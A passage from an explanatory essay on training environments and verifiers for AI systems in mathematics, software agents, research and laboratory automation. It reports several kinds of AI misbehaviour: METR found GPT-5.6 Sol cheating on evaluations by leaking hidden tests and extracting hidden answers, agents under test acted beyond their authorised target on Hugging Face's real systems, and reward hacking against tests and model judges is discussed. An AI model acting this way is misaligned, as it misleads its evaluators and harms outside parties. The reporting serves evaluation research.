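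About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof, and the share was still about the same in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. AlphaProof Nexus went wrong at this step on the word "density". Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the rest, since more than half of all the results have no formal check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

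Epoch AI's test allows a partial cross-check, because Bloom chose its 68 statements before the release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of them as solved by anyone, up from five in September, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of the 17. This is much better evidence than a company's own selection of its best results, but it doesn't show how the model reached its solutions. OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published the prompts for only ten.

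### Which conditions mathematics meets

A language model writing mathematics barely needs a simulator, because its reasoning changes nothing outside the text and it can freely start again from any point. DeepSeek's model made 16 attempts at each question, always starting from the beginning, while AlphaProof's tree search also returned to states in the middle of a proof.

The verifier is exact for final answers and for Lean proofs of a correctly stated theorem, but much weaker for proofs written in prose. No automatic check measures whether mathematicians can understand a proof or find the question worth asking. Much of the criticism of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns these two points. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI garbage", and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of her favourite problems.

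A known answer gives a fixed way to judge a response, and a Lean statement fixes the goal of a research problem, but choosing which statements deserve attention is still an open problem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's release are so specific that the model may have posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. If the model did pose them, it has begun to do a part of research that Hubert and colleagues left open for AlphaProof.

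Textbooks and contests supply hundreds of thousands of practice problems with answers, and Absolute Zero shows one way for a model to write its own problems. Open problems are a poor source of reward because an unsolved problem gives the learner no signal, and nobody knows which ones it could solve.

These models learn from more human knowledge than any of the narrow systems did, and it is hard to separate the effect of that knowledge from what RL adds. An open problem has no published solution to copy, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to known methods may solve even a famous one. Yue and colleagues could compare models before and after RL because both versions were public. Outsiders cannot do the same for the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts, where the comparison would be most interesting, because OpenAI has not released it.

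## Software and computer-use agents in built training environments

A programming agent edits files and runs commands, and each command affects what the next one will do, whereas writing a proof changes nothing outside the text. Before such an agent can learn by trial and error, developers have to build a small environment where it can break things harmlessly and start again.

### The parts of an environment

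Most of these environments follow the pattern of SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent receives a software project and an issue, a report of a problem with the project. The agent has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code that solves the problem. The issues come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

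Suppose a calendar program gives February 28 days in every year. An environment built around this fault contains a frozen copy of the project, packaged with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. The agent's task is to fix the issue "February 2024 is a day short", using a command line and a text editor. The tests are small programs that check whether February has 28 days in 2023 and 29 in 2024, and the reward depends on whether they pass. A reset replaces the copy with a new one.

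Training environments for agents that use a computer through its screen need the same parts. The frozen copy might be of a web shop, the tools are a mouse and keyboard, and the check might search the shop's database for the order the agent was supposed to place.

| Part | Board game | Coding environment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | one opening position | a copy of a project, and training needs many projects |
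| Actions | the legal moves | any command the computer accepts |
| Goal | fixed by the rules | a description that may leave things out |
| Result | certain and immediate | tests that take time and cover only some cases |
| Reset | set up the pieces | open a new copy and remove any trace of the answer |
| Difficulty | rises with the opponent, a copy of the learner | depends on who or what supplies the tasks |

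An agent could pass both calendar tests by adding a line that returns 29 whenever the year is 2024, but the program would still give the wrong answer for 2028. AlphaDev's tests for short sorts were complete, so a shortcut like this would have failed them, but nobody can test every input to an ordinary program.

Resets are harder too, because a project usually includes a record of its past changes, which may contain the correct code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its AI model rankings because some models had copied solutions from these records.

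### One agent plants bugs and another repairs them

People curated early collections of training tasks by hand, such as SWE-Gym's 2,400 tasks from 11 Python projects. Later methods automated this work. R2E-Gym turns past code changes into more than 8,000 tasks, and SWE-smith inserts bugs into 128 projects to make 50,000. But a fixed set of tasks doesn't get harder as the agent improves.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one language model both plants bugs and repairs them. As the injector, the model explores a project, works out how to run the tests and damages the code. It then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the calendar program, it might remove the leap-year rule and the test for 2024.

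Automatic checks then confirm that the chosen tests passed before the damage and that some of them now fail. They also restore each damaged file on its own. If at least one failing test then passes, the file contributes to the bug.

In its second role, as the solver, the model receives the damaged project and the tests that the injector removed. The environment first erases the project's history so the solver can't look up the old code. Before grading, the environment restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

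The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts, typically eight, that repair the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

The injector receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs in four, and −0.575 for one it repairs in seven. The injector therefore does best with bugs that are hard but not nearly impossible. If the solver could repair a bug in 5% of attempts, all eight would fail about two times in three, and the injector would usually receive the penalty. Its best choice is a bug that the solver repairs about once in four or five attempts.

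When the solver fails, its faulty patch can become a new task, in which the solver must fix a project that contains both the original bug and the failed repair. The bugs in these tasks resemble those that programmers create by accident.

Wei and colleagues started from a coding model with 32 billion weights that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro. A comparison model trained on the same projects, but with issues and tests that people had written or selected, scored lower throughout training. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, while the self-play tasks consisted only of code and tests, so the skill carried over to a kind of instruction that the model had not practised on. Scores on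 SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about two points, well below the overall gain, but small differences between versions of the method may be noise.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. A model that practised only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept making new ones. Rewarding the injector only for producing valid bugs, regardless of difficulty, worked almost as well as the full formula. The benefit therefore seems to come more from producing fresh bugs with the current model than from the reward for difficulty. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

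Self-play for coding has a weakness that self-play for chess does not, because the injector, which plants bugs for the solver to fix, writes the task. In chess, neither player can change what counts as a win, so more self-play keeps revealing what the rules imply. Wei and colleagues point out that an injector could write code that fails at random and make the rest of the project unreadable, which would hold the solver's success rate at the level that earns the injector the most reward. Even without such manipulation, an injector could keep producing harder versions of one kind of bug, and the solver would learn little else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limited self-play tied to many real projects, whereas AlphaZero's designers could run more games.

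The run was also short, using about 2.5 billion tokens, enough for about 19,000 attempts of the maximum length. Actual attempts were probably shorter and so more numerous, but even 190,000 would be under 1% of AlphaZero's 44 million self-play chess games. The word "superintelligent" in the paper's title describes an ambition, since the results show a mid-sized model improving on benchmarks where other models already did well.

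### When the tests are wrong

The benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used also have faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found that serious faults in the tests or description made 59.4% of the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

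In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some unstated detail. One test for pylint, a Python tool, imports a function named `get_annotation`. A correct patch that gives the function any other name fails before the test can check the patch's behavior. Tests can also be too wide. A problem from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one fault in a function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. Models often repaired the described fault but still failed the tests.

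The 59.4% applies only to problems that were already giving a strong model trouble, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 of those 138 problems, or about 16% of all 500. A model that relied only on the descriptions could hardly score above 84% without lucky guesses. A model could do better by remembering the real project from its pretraining, and OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score can partly reflect memory.

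OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15% to 24% of the cases as unsolvable. The audit's figure includes only unsolvable cases, which may explain part of the difference.

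Faulty tests do more damage in training than in evaluation. An overly narrow test can reject a correct patch, which lowers the model's score. In training, the rejection also makes the model less likely to write that patch again and more likely to write whatever happens to pass. Wei and colleagues' solver avoids the problem of unstated names because it sees the tests it has to pass. Their comparison between self-play and human-made tasks should also hold despite the faults in the benchmarks, because both models were scored on the same tests, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret.

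### Passing without doing the task

Tests can also accept work that they should reject, and reward hacking exploits this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was evaluating the model, not training it, but a model rewarded for these tricks in training would learn to use them more often.

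The cheating made it almost impossible to state how capable the model is. METR summarises capability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. For example, a model might attempt ten tasks that take people 16 hours, solve three honestly, fail three and cheat on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. The estimated horizon would be below, at or above 16 hours, respectively.

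| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That rule may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the loopholes had been closed. Counting cheating as success rewards skill at breaking the test. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

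METR concluded from other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to detect, but would worry more if a later model seemed to cheat much less, because training might have taught that model to hide its cheating.

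### ARC-AGI-3, a game with unexplained rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces games as a test of how efficiently an AI system learns something new. Unlike coding environments, which have open-ended rules and unreliable checks, the games have fixed rules and an exact check, but the player is not told the rules or the goal.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

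If an agent completes a level in n actions and the human benchmark is h, it scores (h/n)² on that level, capped slightly above the human score. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the benchmark gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game, and an uncompleted level scores 0. Suppose an agent matches the benchmark on the first level of such a game, needs twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, for the game.

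*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that StochasticGoose, a network trained by RL, led an early ranking on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | limited | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | limited | 0.5% |
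| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | limited | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | limited | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | extended | 99.9% |

Much of the difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and sends back its moves. OpenAI had found the problem earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

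OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on games that developers had not seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. There, Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000, and it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none".

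The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, because both come from the standard harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. It was achieved with general memory settings that OpenAI uses in its products, which contain no hints about these games. Results from a harness built for particular games would be weaker evidence. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

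In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human who finished the level in 96% of cases, and on average about half as many. This does not make it superhuman, since the comparison is with the median player, not the best. The test games are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. But the foundation believes that earlier models trained on many puzzles resembling its previous benchmarks, and outsiders cannot check whether Astra practised on similar games.

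ARC Prize also tried Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs that found routes, worked out combat and predicted the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. In effect, Astra built a simulator of the game without being given the rules. MuZero also learned a model of its games, but its largest Atari run needed 20 billion frames of play. Astra built its simulator within a single game, without changing its weights, by drawing on skills from its earlier training.

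OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, the Brazilian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) described it as the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but also reported that users complained of failures. A score of 100% would be 0.1 points above the previous model's score in the Provider Adapter harness, but 37 points above it in the Standard harness.

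### The five questions for built environments

A coding environment is a nearly exact simulator of the project it copies, and it can restart at any time. But it is slow (Wei and colleagues allowed up to 90 seconds for a single run of the tests), and it leaves out the users and outside services that real software depends on. Its separation from real systems can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test acted on real systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test OpenAI designed after this incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

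Coding's biggest weakness compared with chess and Lean is its verifier. Tests can reject correct work, accept wrong work or leak the answer, and an agent with command-line access has many ways to look for such flaws. Improving tests and closing loopholes helps, but each fix covers only the failures that someone has noticed. Work without tests needs other kinds of graders.

The rules of a coding task are open, because the agent can run any command and the description rarely states everything that users want. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 are closed, and the results from Astra show that a general model can discover fixed rules without being told them. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals and mechanics that always work the same way, unlike much of the real world. Discovering what a customer wants from a program is harder than discovering how a maze works, partly because what the customer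 wants may change.

Coding agents are acquiring a supply of training tasks faster than they are meeting the other conditions. Programs can now produce tens of thousands of tasks, and self-play can keep producing new ones as the solver improves. Nobody has shown how long this can continue before the injector learns to earn its reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing. The tasks also depend on the variety of the real projects they are built from.

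Those projects contain human knowledge, as do the code and text used to pretrain the model. Wei and colleagues removed the issue descriptions and the ready-made tasks, but their injector has to choose its tests from files already in the project. Tests written by programmers therefore still determine which repairs earn a reward, even in the method that relies least on human-made tasks.

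## Research and laboratory work, where checking is slow

A coding agent can find out within a minute or two whether its patch passes the tests. An expert may need days to judge a research paper, and a biological reaction may spend a day in an incubator before anyone can measure the result. A system learning research or laboratory work therefore gets far fewer corrections, and it matters more that each one is right.

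### Research questions without an answer key

Agents have beaten human experts at some kinds of AI research, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where a program can score every attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the two original papers, and had spent months on the questions, then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

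The usual alternative to checking the research directly is to submit machine-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances. However, acceptance depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

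One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the nature of new data, for models that make predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 points out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificially altered data and claimed more than the evidence supported. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. The reviewers also found little new in the papers, and the dense writing made it hard for them to tell what mattered.

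The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduces every result. People patched a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose, but they did not have to rescue any experiment. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own early ideas.

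The agents then gave up on those ideas after weak tests. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again. Both agents responded to repeated rejections from their software reviewers by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, the agent instead spent its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying hypotheses, and little was left when the agent began to scale up a candidate solution.

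Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the research team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could shift a borderline score, but the specific faults they found, such as a general claim based on a few failed attempts, do not depend on the reviewers' taste. It is less clear whether the result is strong evidence about the speed of AI progress, because much of the work may consist of raising a known score, which agents do well.

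### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

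Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition, and agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. A language-model classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably skews the sample towards work with clear results. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents produced.

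OpenAI's claim is compatible with the rejection of the papers, because an intern has a supervisor who chooses the question and notices when an approach has failed, and the agents in the shadow experiment had nobody to do either. Learning to choose questions and notice failures by trial and error would take a great many judged attempts. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million responses in training. If an expert needed one day to judge each research paper, judging that many papers would take more than 20,000 working years.

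### Robots that run a model's experiments

In a laboratory, a measurement can replace the expert's opinion. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find recipes for cell-free protein synthesis that produce a protein at the lowest cost per gram. This method makes proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of DNA, the insides of broken-open bacteria (the cell extract) and other ingredients. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure its amount from the light.

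In each round, GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 wells. A plate held 78 recipes, each repeated four times, along with reference samples. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours, measured the light and returned the data, which GPT-5 used to design the next round.

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
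|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | reworked some ingredients so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 1 | 32 | nothing major |
| 2 | 64 | added ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 the internet, data tools and the paper with the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | nothing major |
| 5 | 128 | used a rubric to choose among GPT-5's designs |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The largest visible improvement came in round 3, when people changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much came from GPT-5's growing experience and how much from better materials and a published recipe to build on. However, GPT-5 had already proposed several of the published recipe's key ingredients before it saw the paper.

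Part of the saving appears to have come from the laboratory's protocol. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and the protocol used a smaller, fixed amount of each in every well. The new mixture cost about $1,280 a litre instead of $1,676, but the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary account for only about $65 of the nearly $400 saved. GPT-5's recipes still helped produce more protein from less extract and DNA.

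The plates also did not reliably predict the results of the final test. The record-setting comparison used small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the plates' wells do. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, while another recipe yielded 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in the plates. Ranking the two by plate results alone would have put the second recipe first. When the researchers used one of the new recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in a standard laboratory test, so a good recipe for the glowing protein may need more work for others.

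### The rate of feedback

Later projects used a laboratory that the chemistry company Molecule.one built for AI models. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, from which chemists chose four. One was to add a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists use to join molecules through nitrogen. Over two cycles and 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand and got higher yields in 11. They had also corrected the plans, for example by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. Another of the four proposals turned out to be wrong.

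In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one paired Maria with Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Chinese IT之家 report *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, within three days the system proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks join directly, with the whole process in one container. Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that. Almost all the experiments failed to remove the nitrogen because two ingredients used in nearly every one reacted with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair worked. After the chemists and the AI replaced the faulty ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and then six of seven in the single-container version.

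Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the length of the whole project as 31 days, but the laboratory can run much faster than that suggests. The company's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports 12,000 reactions a week.

| System | Results | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 1,360 a second |
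| Molecule.one's laboratory | 12,000 reactions | a week | one every 50 seconds |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 36,000 recipes | 6 months | one every 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 and Maria | 10,080 reactions | 3 months | one every 13 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Maria | 487 reactions | 31 days | one every hour and a half |

GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested 36,000 recipes in six months, while AlphaZero finished that many games in half a minute. A chemical yield gives more information than a win or a loss, and a model that has read the chemistry literature needs fewer attempts than a beginner. Smith and colleagues believe that a laboratory of this kind produces enough data to support RL. That may be true for improving one reaction, but 36,000 results are less than 1% of the number of attempts R1-Zero needed, and its answers cost almost nothing to check.

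The number of rounds limits learning too. Robots can run 384 experiments at once, but a mistake shared by all of them stays hidden until the whole batch is finished, as researchers found in the Gemini project. AlphaZero's network changed throughout training, so it could start losing games because of a bad habit almost immediately. Smaller batches would expose mistakes sooner but mean more waiting.

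Measurements also need interpreting. In 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A robot can measure a sample in minutes, but a specialist may need much longer to decide whether it is a new material.

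### Robots that practise in simulation

A robot learning to walk falls over, wears out its motors and needs someone to put it back on its feet. Researchers therefore often train the policy in a simulator, where thousands of copies can practise at once. The simulator is never exact, because friction, loose joints and motor delays are hard to reproduce. A policy that relies on simulated friction may drop things when it controls a real robot.

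In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real performance with a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it. They counted up to 50 successes in a row. The policy typically reached 50 in simulation, but its median on the real hand was 13. They had narrowed the gap by varying the block's size, the friction, the sensor noise and much else in the simulator from one attempt to the next. A policy trained without this variation had a median of zero on the real hand. The variation also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about three years to about 100.

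Real data can also correct a simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone in simulation, flew it on the real track, and used the recorded errors to adjust the simulator before training further. Their drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, a superhuman result in the physical world, though on one track and in stable conditions. The human pilots could continue after a crash if their drone still flew, but the program had not been trained to do this.

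A learner can also build its own simulator, usually called a world model. MuZero used its learned model to look ahead before each move. The Dreamer programs compress what they observe into a short internal summary and learn to predict the next summary and the reward after each action. They then train their policy on sequences generated by this model, typically 15 steps long, and collect more real experience with the improved policy. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. The program also learned, without human demonstrations, to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of preparatory steps.

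Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran the same method directly on robots in *DayDreamer*. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, with no simulator and nobody resetting it. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again. Training on the real machine removes the gap between simulation and reality, but in that hour the robot learned only one way of walking on one floor.

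Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is a much broader world model. It learned from video and turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through. It could supply many different practice environments without anyone programming them. But DeepMind acknowledged that the scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes and that agents could take only a limited range of actions. A scene can also look right but have incorrect physics, which a policy trained there would learn.

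### Rubrics and model judges

Where no program or instrument can score the work, developers increasingly use a language model as a judge, often with a rubric that assigns points to each criterion. A rubric for a proposed experiment might give three points for a control, two for repeating each measurement and one for explaining the choice of ingredients. The judge adds up the points for the criteria it finds in the proposal, and the total becomes the reward. This method takes seconds and works in any field that people can describe in words, but it also rewards a plan for mentioning a control, whether or not the control is sensible.

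Smith and colleagues could compare such scores with measurements. In three rounds, another language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored GPT-5's designs. In two rounds they chose designs at random from those that passed the automatic check, and in the last they scored GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by experts. Excellent recipes came from designs with low scores as well as high ones, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scores. The comparison is rough because much else changed between rounds, but it gives no sign that the judging model could recognise a good recipe.

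The software reviewers in the research test did better. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the data was hand-picked, but they buried these among minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject", while the experts clearly rejected the papers. One tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable reviewers could make quick progress possible through RL. They add that their test can't show whether these reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

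A judge that agrees with people at the start of training may stop agreeing once a model trains against it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a judge on people's comparisons of summaries, optimised models against it to different degrees, and asked people to compare the results. A little optimisation produced summaries that people preferred. With more, the judge's scores kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell.

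People's judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large judge stand in for them and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. They then optimised against a smaller judge and tracked the large one's score. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large judge's score followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

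The true score is d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones (the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α reflects how well the small judge agrees with the large one at the start, and β reflects how quickly that agreement breaks down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10, while the small judge's score rises throughout. RL followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger judges and more training comparisons delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

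Developers can stop training early, as DeepSeek did with R1's trained graders, or keep retraining the judge model on new human verdicts. Stopping early limits how much the model can learn, and collecting new verdicts takes up the expert time that the judge was meant to save. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but anything its writer forgot to include creates an opportunity for reward hacking.

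### Five questions for slow feedback

An agent doing AI research needs no simulator because it can run real experiments on real models, but each experiment may take hours on expensive chips. Laboratories cannot return a reaction to an earlier state, so they run many copies side by side, and Smith and colleagues found that reagents and disposable materials cost more than staff. Roboticists have fast simulators and are learning to correct them with real data. Making the robot hand robust took about 30 times as much simulated practice.

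Laboratory and robotics work has better verifiers than research papers do. The light from a protein and the position of a block are quick to measure, though the plate measurements did not correctly predict which recipe would do best in tubes. Checking a research paper reliably still takes an expert days. Model judges cost little to run, but nobody has shown that they can pick out good research, or that their judgements would stay reliable if a system were trained against them.

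Ginkgo's researchers kept their problem almost closed by using a fixed list of ingredients and a program that rejected impossible designs. They had to expand the list when GPT-5 suggested useful additions, and several enzymes it proposed were not for sale. A research question has no such list, and both agents made mistakes on choices that no rule covered, such as when to abandon an approach.

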